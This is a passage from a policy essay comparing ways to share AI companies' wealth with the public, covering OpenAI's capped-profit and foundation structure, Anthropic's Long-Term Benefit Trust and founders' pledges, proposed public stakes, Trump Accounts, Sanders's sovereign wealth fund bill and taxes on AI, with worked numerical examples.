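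The clause was one possible source of money for this fund. But Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the trust, considers the original version "likely insufficient", because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. In *The Missing Institution*, she looks at other ways to pay for a worldwide dividend, including shares in AI companies, taxes, and a charge on large companies that replace many of their workers with AI. Companies would have to pay the charge to use the most advanced models, so it would depend on AI developers agreeing to cut off customers who refused.

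Windfall Trust now devotes much of its effort to advising governments. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of policies for dealing with economic disruption from AI, and CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes the trust as a "policy accelerator". AI companies' own proposals also rely on the state. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Anthropic has proposed introducing wage insurance and investment accounts for the public now, and adding regular cash payments and new taxes only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels.

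## Company structures that reserve a share for the public

A company can build the public's share into its ownership instead of signing a windfall clause. It can let a charity or trust hold some of its shares or choose some of its directors. OpenAI has tried this the longest, and has changed its structure twice to raise more money. Anthropic lets an outside trust choose most of its directors but leaves the profits to its shareholders.

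### OpenAI's charter and profit cap

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders to pay. Elon Musk and other backers committed $1 billion but expected to spend only "a tiny fraction of this in the next few years", according to The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015).

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The charter didn't specify how much money or access anyone would receive.

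A year later, OpenAI had decided that it needed billions of dollars for computers and staff, and that no existing legal structure would let it raise enough while serving its mission. It therefore created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, as OpenAI (2019) explained. Investors and employees could earn money up to a limit, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. They also signed agreements accepting that the charter came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake.

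The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that investment would have earned $1.5 billion without the cap, the other $500 million would go to the nonprofit.

Later investors negotiated their own caps. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* notes that Altman described the cap as "single digits" in 2021, and that press reports in 2023 said it would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap doubles in about four years and is about six times as high after ten. If the reports were right, OpenAI had begun to weaken the promise well before dropping it.

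### Comparing the cap with a fixed stake

In October 2025 OpenAI turned the capped company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the shares, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the remaining 47%. Returns on these shares are not capped.

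Whether the nonprofit gained or lost from this depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the company pays out its entire value once, and all the caps add up to $500 billion. That total is invented, but it would fit $100 million invested under the 100-fold cap and $70 billion under an average cap of seven. If *V* is the value of the company, the nonprofit receives:

under the cap: *V* − $500 billion, or nothing if *V* is smaller than that

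with a fixed stake: 0.26 × *V*

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $0 | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $750 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The cap gives the nonprofit more than the 26% stake does once the company is worth over $676 billion, or about 1.35 times the total of the caps. The example leaves out taxes and any new shares that would shrink the 26%. It also leaves out the nonprofit's direct stake before the change, which Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, puts at about 2%, and a warrant that gives the foundation extra shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The warrant would add nothing at the values in the table,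 but could add a lot above them.

The nonprofit may have given up something in the exchange, even if the table suggests otherwise at OpenAI's value at the time, about $500 billion. A company's value today is an average over possible futures. If OpenAI had an even chance of ending up worth $1 trillion or nothing, the nonprofit could expect $250 billion on average under the cap, but only $130 billion from a 26% stake.

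Raising more money changes the comparison again, because each new investor adds another cap. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reports that OpenAI raised $11 billion in November 2026, after a $122 billion round in March. If OpenAI had raised the money from both rounds under a sevenfold cap, the caps would total about $1.43 trillion. That exceeds the company's $1.25 trillion valuation, so the nonprofit would receive nothing. Under a twofold cap, the nonprofit would receive $484 billion, well above the $325 billion it would receive from a fixed stake.

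### What the attorneys general can enforce

The people a charity is supposed to help usually can't sue it. In Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, the attorney general represents them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, who then negotiated conditions for the new plan.

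Under those conditions, the foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. A committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. That rule doesn't cover prices or access, so directors deciding how much to charge a hospital can still consider profit.

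Bonta obtained his conditions in a signed contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the contract alone. The company must also give the foundation reasonable access to its models, research and staff without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

The contract is weaker on changes that the foundation accepts. The foundation's control rests on a special class of shares, which its board can give up. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission, let someone else take control or lose its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can't veto these changes, but three weeks is enough time to ask a court to step in. The contract also sets no minimum for the foundation's grants and doesn't specify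 who should receive them.

Critics doubt that the foundation will stand up to the company, because nearly the same people run both. At the time of the change, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI agreed to remove one of them from that board within a year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

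The nonprofit's board used its power against the company's management once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The board had the legal power to remove him, but could not use it successfully against employees and investors who were ready to take the business elsewhere.

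In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit challenging OpenAI's change of direction (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). If a co-founder with Musk's money can't win such a case, ordinary people have little hope of winning one, and enforcement is left mostly to the two attorneys general. Both are elected, and their successors may care less about OpenAI.

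### What the foundation owns and spends

The foundation's assets grew from about $14 million at the start of 2025 to about $167 billion at the end, which made it the largest charity in the United States. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the tax filing, which lists $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. OpenAI's valuation has risen a great deal since, so the stake is probably worth much more now, even though new investors have diluted it.

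The OpenAI Foundation's spending is still small. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026). American private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their assets each year. That would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it isn't legally a private foundation.

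In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), announced an initial $25 billion commitment, with no deadline, to curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI. At its pace over the past eight months, the foundation would take almost 17 years to approve that much. However, a new foundation can reasonably start slowly, and selling a large stake in an unlisted company takes time.

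Taylor's two causes could help people far from California, including the maize farmer if one of the cures is for malaria, but the farmer has no right to any of the foundation's money. If the foundation sold all its assets at their 2025 value and divided the proceeds equally among everyone in the world, each person would receive a single payment of about $20.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The trust receives no profits, but it holds a special share that lets it elect most of the directors.

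Before Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, the trust could fill four of the seven board seats, one of which was vacant in October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The listing added new classes of share, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
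| N | Business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most directors | No |
| F | The seven founders, through a joint company | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Other employees | A few specific matters | No |

The founders can therefore win any general shareholder vote and choose the remaining directors, however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow the Class A vote (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

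The trust's power is also limited, since it has no authority over daily management. The agreement that governs it was not public before the listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. On that reading, the trust protects the public mainly against future managers and outside investors, and much less if the current founders and employees lose interest in the mission.

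The listing also allowed many more shareholders to sue Anthropic for neglecting its public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders who bring such a case against a public benefit corporation need at least 2% of its shares, which would cost $30 billion at Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough. Shareholders may be happy for the directors to favour profit, though. The public can't sue, and since Anthropic isn't a charity, no attorney general represents humanity as its beneficiary.

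### What Anthropic's founders have pledged

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Each holds about 240 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At the listing price of $83, the pledge was worth:

7 × 240 million × $83 × 0.8 ≈ $112 billion

That is about two thirds of the OpenAI Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. But the foundation already owns its shares, whereas the Anthropic shares still belong to the founders. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not fixed the timing, amounts or recipients, and any founder can withdraw.

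The sum also changes with the share price. A month before the listing, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the same promise at about $79 billion. A fall like the one in Intel's shares after June 2026 would reduce $112 billion to about $45 billion.

Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Faisal reports that the company has put in 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion a few days after the listing. But *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes the 5% as a plan. How well the commitment protects the public depends on whether the fund's managers are independent of Anthropic.

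A stock market listing makes all these promises easier to keep, because charities can sell listed shares at a known price. Many employees, some of whom also intend to give, can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders, who own less than a tenth of the company, have less reason than most owners to keep their shares, because their 50.1% of the votes comes from the special share.

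### Whether such structures give way when money is needed

OpenAI's history supports the critics who expect these structures to yield to investors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, adopted capped returns for investors when donations weren't enough, and replaced the cap with ordinary shares when it wanted far more capital. Investors pushed for the second change. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, had negotiated the right to take back $10 billion of a $30 billion investment if the restructuring failed. Public Citizen, in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, urged the attorneys general to reject the exchange even though the nonprofit would receive a $100 billion stake.

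Taylor replies that the foundation gets major resources before AGI arrives and that its stake grows with the company. This reply is strong if the caps would have kept investors away. An undiluted 26% stake is worth $325 billion at the current valuation. In the earlier example, with caps of $500 billion and no new money, the nonprofit would receive that much only if OpenAI were worth at least $825 billion, about a third less than its current valuation. So the public purpose gained from the change if keeping the caps would have reduced the company's value by more than about a third. A reduction that large is plausible for a company that has raised $133 billion in one year, although Microsoft invested more than $13 billion while the caps were in force.

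The reply is much weaker in the case of extreme success, which the cap was meant for. Even if OpenAI had raised all its 2026 money under a sevenfold cap, the nonprofit would have been owed about $3.6 trillion of a $5 trillion company, against $1.3 trillion with a fixed stake. The cap would therefore have been worth more than the stake in that case if it had more than about a 36% chance of surviving. A sceptic can answer that nobody would have handed over $3.6 trillion, and the cap's record gives little reason to expect even a 36% chance, since OpenAI dropped it after six years, before any profits had reached the cap.

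The experience of both companies suggests that investors object less to outside control than to a limit on their returns. OpenAI's nonprofit kept the right to appoint directors when it lost its claim to profits above the cap, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion while a trust chose most of its board. Outside control doesn't reduce investors' returns until someone uses it to turn down money, so if the trust's directors ever refuse a profitable release, Anthropic's investors may want that power changed too.

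## Public shareholding in AI companies and its rival, taxation

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund hold shares for the public's benefit, but no citizen owns those shares or has a say in how the two bodies use them. Some politicians and executives want citizens, or the state on their behalf, to own part of the AI companies directly. The companies could hand over shares voluntarily, or Congress could require it. Congress could instead leave ownership as it is and tax AI more heavily.

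### The talks about a 5% stake

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets", a stake in AI's growth. The U.S. Senate bill on the subject quotes this wording. The proposal commits OpenAI to very little, since its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's policy ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

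President Trump took up the idea in June, telling reporters that making the public a partner in AI "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that Trump planned to discuss it with AI companies, although no legal mechanism for such a stake existed.

A month later, The Irish Times reported early talks about OpenAI giving the Trump administration a 5% stake (*OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, 2026). A person familiar with the talks told Axios they were very preliminary and that OpenAI wanted other AI developers to give similar stakes (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*). No agreement appears to have followed by early December 2026. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still outlining plans to share their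 wealth with the public (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*, 2026).

A 5% stake would be a large gift but a small income for each citizen. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would be worth $62.5 billion. If a fund paid out 5% of that each year to 340 million Americans, each would receive:

0.05 × $62.5 billion ÷ 340 million ≈ $9 a year

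If Anthropic and SpaceX also gave 5%, the payment would rise to about $33. The fund would need cash to make even that payment, and none of these companies is an obvious source of large dividends.

The companies may also be offering shares as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit, as Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like an attempt to win favour with the administration. A law that took half of OpenAI would cost its shareholders $625 billion, so giving away $62.5 billion in shares would pay for itself if it made such a law ten percentage points less likely.

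### Trump Accounts or a sovereign fund

The shares could go into one national fund or into millions of private accounts. A 2025 law created Trump Accounts, tax-advantaged investment accounts for American children. Companies can already put shares into them, so this route doesn't need a new law. According to Axios, a government stake in the AI companies probably would need one, because the government took its Intel shares under a law about chip factories.

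SpaceX, which develops frontier AI as well as rockets, has gone furthest toward public shareholding. In November 2026, SpaceX (2026) promised one new share to every active Trump Account, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised to match it. *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026) values the two shares together at about $255 per child, or nearly $18 billion for the 70 million accounts. SpaceX planned to transfer its shares in December. Musk is due to transfer his in June 2027, when he can first do so.

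SpaceX would spend no cash on its half. It already has 13.58 billion shares, so issuing 70 million more would shrink existing shareholders' stakes by about 0.5%. Musk owns about 45% and would bear almost half of that dilution. Each new share carries one vote, while Musk and other insiders hold shares with ten votes each, so the 70 million children would together have about 0.1% of the votes and Musk would keep about 82%.

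The gift could also turn out much smaller if unclaimed accounts don't count as active, and Lin notes that SpaceX has not said whether they do. The government opened more than 60 million of the 70 million accounts automatically, and parents have to claim an account before they can manage it. Families generally can't sell donated shares for five years, or until the child's account leaves its growth period if that comes sooner, so they also bear the risk that the price falls. SpaceX's shares fell about 13% in the five weeks after Musk's first promise (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*).

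Once a share is in a child's account, neither SpaceX nor a later Congress can easily take it back. This is an advantage over a fund, whose rules Congress can change. But accounts are poorly suited to helping people who lose work to AI. A 50-year-old translator is too old for one, and a family whose income has collapsed may have to wait years before it can sell. A fund could send money wherever unemployment rose. Anthropic has proposed investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. These would keep the advantage of individual ownership and include adults.

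Anthropic has so far chosen neither a government fund nor Trump Accounts for its own shares. It is giving a 5% stake to a fund that it set up itself, and says the fund is structured so that the stake increases as the company grows. The fund may focus partly on the labour market (The National, *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash*, 2026). Musk urged Anthropic to give shares directly to the public, and the company did not say whether it would (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that one of Anthropic's founders plans to make a large personal gift to Trump Accounts (Reuters, *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says*, 2026).

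### A law that would take half

The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would not rely on voluntary gifts. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 4825 on 18 June 2026, according to the U.S. Senate record. It has not become law, and it will lapse and have to be reintroduced unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The bill imposes a tax that companies must pay in their own shares. It covers any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 94 times that many operations. Because the threshold is based on receipts, a company above it owes the tax even if it loses billions.

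The $200 million threshold is low enough that a firm making self-steering tractors could meet it, though Sanders describes his targets as the largest AI companies. The definition also isn't limited to American companies, so it seems to cover the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, but it is hard to see how the US Treasury would make TSMC issue shares.

The tax continues until the Treasury holds half the company. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, because issuing 50 would give it only a third.

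| | Private shares | Treasury's shares | Treasury's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| After the tax | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After 20 more shares for staff | 120 | 120 | 50% |
| If the Treasury's part rises to 60% as a penalty | 100 | 150 | 60% |

The company receives nothing for the Treasury's shares. If it had 100 shares and was worth $1,000, it is still worth about $1,000 after giving the Treasury another 100, so each share falls from $10 to about $5. The private shareholders lose about half their wealth in the company. The company can't prevent this by buying shares back first, because the bill ignores buybacks when it counts how many shares the company owes. Whenever the company later issues shares to investors or employees, it must give the Treasury the same number.

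The Treasury also receives a matching amount of every class of share, so founders can't protect their control with shares that carry extra votes. At Larkfield, the invented AI company, the founders' ten-vote shares give them 52.6% of the votes. After the tax, they would have 26.3% and the Treasury would have half.

This rule works less well for companies with unusual structures. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the company's directors through one special share. The bill leaves unclear who would choose those directors if the Treasury received a matching share and disagreed with the trust.

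### Breaking up companies and running the fund

The bill would make the many companies that also do things unrelated to AI separate the two within 90 days after it became law. Google would have to split its AI business from its other businesses, and SpaceX its AI business from its rocket business. An AI company could not share directors with other kinds of company, lend to them or own part of them. No company with another line of business could hold an AI company, so Microsoft would probably have to give up its stake in OpenAI.

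Ninety days is very little time for the separation. The breakup of the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s took two years after the company and the US government had agreed to it. The tax would apply from the deadline even if the separation weren't finished, but the bill doesn't explain how the Treasury would take half of a business that does not yet have its own shares.

A seven-member commission would hold the shares and cast the votes. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members could not own shares in AI companies or have worked for one in the previous two years, and they could not join one for five years after leaving the commission. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct.

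The commission would put as many representatives on each board as its votes allowed. Their goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, and they could pursue these even at shareholders' expense. High returns are not among their goals, even though the fund is supposed to pay the public.

With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder to pass one. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but the bill forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies. If the commission voted to delay a dangerous model at OpenAI and a similar one at Anthropic, the companies could argue that it had broken this rule.

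### Penalties and moving abroad

A company that paid too little would owe extra shares. The drafters seem to have wanted to raise the Treasury's stake to 60%, as in the table, but the formula adds the penalty to the original tax. Read literally, it would make a company that paid nothing owe 250 new shares for every 100 existing ones, giving the Treasury 71%. The penalty for not filing a return is only $1 million, but the company would still owe the shares. Large customers would have to report whom they buy AI products from, which would help the Treasury find companies that didn't file.

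An AI company usually could not escape the bill by moving its headquarters abroad. If a foreign company took over an American AI company, US law would still treat the buyer as American if the old shareholders owned more than half of it. The same would apply if its managers mostly worked in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income were there. A buyer with substantial business in its new home country would be exempt. The bill would not stop researchers from leaving to start a new company in London, which may be the more likely response over ten years.

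### How the fund would pay people

The fund would hold about $7 trillion of shares and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The sum is right:

0.05 × $7 trillion ÷ 340 million ≈ $1,029 a year

That is more than a hundred times the payment from a 5% stake in OpenAI, partly because the bill takes ten times as large a share and partly because it covers the whole industry.

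The bill authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, but Congress would have to pass another law to release the money. It could spend the money on health care or housing instead of sending people cheques, and a future Congress could release nothing.

The harder problem is finding the cash. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, so the fund's main income would be dividends, and AI companies need their cash for data centres. If the companies paid annual dividends of 0.5% of their value, the fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $103 per person.

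To pay $1,029 from dividends alone, the companies would have to pay out 5% of their value each year. Private shareholders own the other half and would receive the same dividend, so the total would be $700 billion a year, close to what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to invest in 2026. The commission could use its votes to press for such dividends, but many companies don't earn enough to pay them.

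The commission might choose to sell shares, since the bill forbids only payments that *require* a sale. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, it would own about 30% of each company after ten years instead of 50%. This is a reasonable way to run a fund, because the remaining shares might still grow in value, but the public would gradually give up the control the bill was meant to provide. Congress could also borrow against the fund or pay people from ordinary taxes, in which case the shares would not fund the cheques, at least at first.

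Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if they lost value. That is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payment would lose income. If AI shares fell by 60% and stayed there, the payment would fall from $1,029 to about $412, perhaps just as many of them were losing their jobs.

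### Whether the courts would allow it

AI companies would certainly sue. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. A law that gives the Treasury half of a company, along with voting rights and board seats, looks a lot like taking property.

The government would reply that this is a tax, and courts give Congress wide freedom over taxes. The bill taxes running an AI business rather than owning shares, which matters because the Constitution makes some taxes on property almost impossible to levy. For a similar reason, the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on doing business as a corporation in *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911). But that tax was 1% of profits above a threshold, payable in money. I doubt a court would treat taking half of a company's votes as the same kind of tax without a long argument.

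The commission also has legal problems. The president could appoint only people from a list drawn up by congressional leaders, and could not freely dismiss them. The Supreme Court has become less willing to let Congress limit the president in such ways. If a court struck down only the protection against dismissal, the fund might survive with a commission that the president could replace at will, which could be worse, from Sanders's point of view, than having no fund.

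### What half-ownership would do to investment

A one-time tax on shares does not change the return on money that companies have already spent. If investors believed the tax would never be repeated, they would have as much reason as before to pay for the next data centre. The bill makes that hard to believe because its requirement for matching shares applies to every future sale of shares.

Suppose a company is worth $1,000 after the first tax, with $500 belonging to private shareholders. It sells $100 of new shares to build a data centre that turns out to be worth $150, so the company is now worth $1,150. But the Treasury receives matching shares, so private shareholders still own only half, or $575. The new investors need $100 of that to break even, which leaves the old ones with $475. The old shareholders have lost $25, even though the data centre is worth 50% more than it cost. They would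 gain only if the data centre were worth more than $200, twice its cost.

If the company borrowed the $100 instead, the same data centre would leave it worth $1,050 after subtracting the debt. The old shareholders' half would be worth $525, so they would gain $25. The bill therefore gives companies a strong reason to borrow, and heavy borrowing makes a crash in AI more dangerous.

In the BIS model of the AI race, companies overinvest, which is a better argument for a modest tax on investment than for a rule that blocks projects worth almost double their cost. A simpler fix would be to drop the matching rule for shares that investors buy at a fair price. In the example, the Treasury's stake would then fall from 50% to about 45%, but it would still gain value if the data centre did well.

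### Political control and the regulator's conflict of interest

A fund that owns half of every AI company could be used for political ends. A president's allies on the commission might press a company to favour friendly newspapers or build data centres in important electoral districts. The rule that no more than four of the seven members may come from one party offers some protection, but it still allows one party a majority.

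A few people already control some of these companies. One man holds about 82% of SpaceX's votes, and seven founders can win any general vote at Anthropic. The commission would at least have to publish its votes every three months. Whether giving it votes would be an improvement depends on whether one trusts political appointees more than founders, and the answer might change after each election. Non-voting shares would avoid this problem but give the public no say in how the companies are run.

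Owning shares also gives the government a reason to go easy on the companies it regulates. Axios points out that the talks about a 5% stake became public while the White House was deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. If officials blocked a model they thought was unsafe, and this reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, or $125 billion, the government would lose $6.25 billion on a 5% stake and $62.5 billion on a 50% stake.

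The government already has such an interest because it taxes profits. If OpenAI's value reflects future profits taxed at 21%, those taxes are worth about $330 billion today, and the same fall would cost the treasury $33 billion. A 5% stake would add only modestly to that interest. But if customers moved to Anthropic, the treasury would collect much of the tax from Anthropic instead, whereas a stake in one company gives the government a reason to care which company wins. If every developer gave the same share, that favouritism would mostly disappear, but the government would still have more to gain from a bigger AI industry than it does through taxes alone.

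Congress could reduce the conflict by separating the people who hold the shares from those who approve models. S. 4825 puts its commission inside the Treasury and makes public safety one of its goals, but the president would still appoint its members and direct most of the regulators. Trump Accounts keep the shares out of officials' hands altogether, but they also give voters in the families of 70 million children a stake in the companies.

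A similar worry is that public shareholding could make the government more likely to rescue a failing AI company. The bill forbids the commission to spend the fund's money on a rescue, but Congress could still use other money, and would feel much more pressure to do so if every household expected a cheque that depended on AI shares.

### Taxes on profits, AI use and automated work

If the aim is only to raise money, Congress can tax AI companies without taking shares in them. Axios quoted Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance, as saying "JUST. TAX. THEM." Some AI executives partly agree. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the inequality AI may cause justifies stronger taxes, either in general or on AI companies specifically. He also warned the very rich that if they opposed a well-designed tax, they would get a badly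 designed one.

The most familiar option is to raise the tax on profits, which is now 21% in the United States. A free 5% stake would give the public a twentieth of the remaining 79%, or about 4% of profits, so raising the tax rate to about 25% would take the same amount. Taking half the company would take as much profit as raising the rate to 60.5%. Shareholders would give up the same profits under Sanders's bill as under an equivalent tax, although the bill looks more moderate as a purchase. Shares would also give the public votes and a claim on value that never shows up as taxable profit.

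A tax on AI use would be harder to avoid than a tax on profit, because a company can wipe out its profit by spending more on research but can't so easily hide its sales. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and in 2025 Amodei suggested that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use could go to the government.

The tax should be a percentage of the price, not a fixed amount per token. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and the tax is $1. If prices fall 13-fold in a year, the same tokens cost 77 cents, and a $1 tax is more than the price. But a percentage tax raises nothing when a company uses its best model internally, for instance to design a drug, because there is no sale. Customers, including the hospital that pays Larkfield for each question, would also pay part of the tax through higher prices. Some might switch to running a published model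 on their own computers, which would raise no tax.

A tax on automated work is more ambitious. In 2017 Bill Gates suggested taxing robots that replace workers much as the government taxes the workers. The publishers in the earlier example pay 1,000 translators $50 million a year. If $15 million of that goes to the state in wage taxes, an equal tax on the AI's work would preserve the state's revenue. AI can do the work for $5 million, so publishers would spend $20 million including the tax and still save $30 million by switching.

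Now suppose the AI costs $40 million. With the tax it costs $55 million, so the publishers keep their translators. Here the tax counteracts a bias toward automation created by taxes on wages. The translators cost $50 million only because of those taxes. They take home $35 million, less than the AI costs to run, so without any taxes publishers might never have considered replacing them. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, found a bias of this kind in the US and estimated that removing it would raise employment by about 4%. Lower taxes on wages would also reduce the bias, and governments would not have to decide what counts as a robot.

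That decision is the main practical difficulty. A publisher that dismisses 1,000 translators has clearly automated their work, but if a new publisher uses AI from its first day, officials would have to guess how many people it would otherwise have hired.

The best tax may also change as AI improves. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that if AI displaces human labour, governments could rely mainly on taxing what people consume. If AI systems later produced most of the economy's value and used much of it themselves, taxes on human consumption would no longer raise enough, and governments would have to tax the AI systems. On this view, a heavy tax on AI use today could be too early, because it would make a useful tool more expensive while the state can still tax most people's wages.

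Anthropic has not chosen between public shareholding and taxation. In October 2025 it published a list of possible responses to AI's effects on the economy, including taxes on tokens, taxes on consumption and a sovereign wealth fund with stakes in AI. It presented them as ideas for research.

### When shares capture what a profit tax misses

Three possible years at Larkfield show how the methods differ. In an ordinary year it makes a profit of $15 billion. In a year of heavy investment it spends an extra $15 billion on research, which leaves no profit but persuades investors that the company is worth more. In a boom its sales double and its profit reaches $60 billion. The company valuations in the table are invented. The rate of the tax on AI sales is chosen so that it raises as much as the profit tax in the ordinary year.

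| | Ordinary year | Heavy investment | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $60 billion | $60 billion | $120 billion |
| Profit | $15 billion | $0 | $60 billion |
| Value of the company | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| Profit tax at 21% | $3.15 billion | $0 | $12.6 billion |
| Tax on AI sales at 5.25% | $3.15 billion | $3.15 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Value of a 5% public stake | $20 billion | $30 billion | $50 billion |

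In the year of heavy investment, the profit tax raises nothing, while the public's shares gain $10 billion in value. The leading AI developers are in this position now, and it is the best argument for shares. Much of the difference is timing, though. If the research succeeds, Larkfield will earn its profits later and the treasury will tax them then.

The profit tax permanently misses profits that are never reported in the country. Larkfield could move its patents and software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay that subsidiary large fees. Its US profit would shrink, but the parent company's shares, including the public's stake, would still reflect the profit abroad. Its founders may also never pay tax on the rise in the value of their own shares, because the United States taxes such gains only on sale and exempts them at death. A public stake gives the public part of the same gain,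 though it doesn't stop the company or its founders from avoiding tax in these ways.

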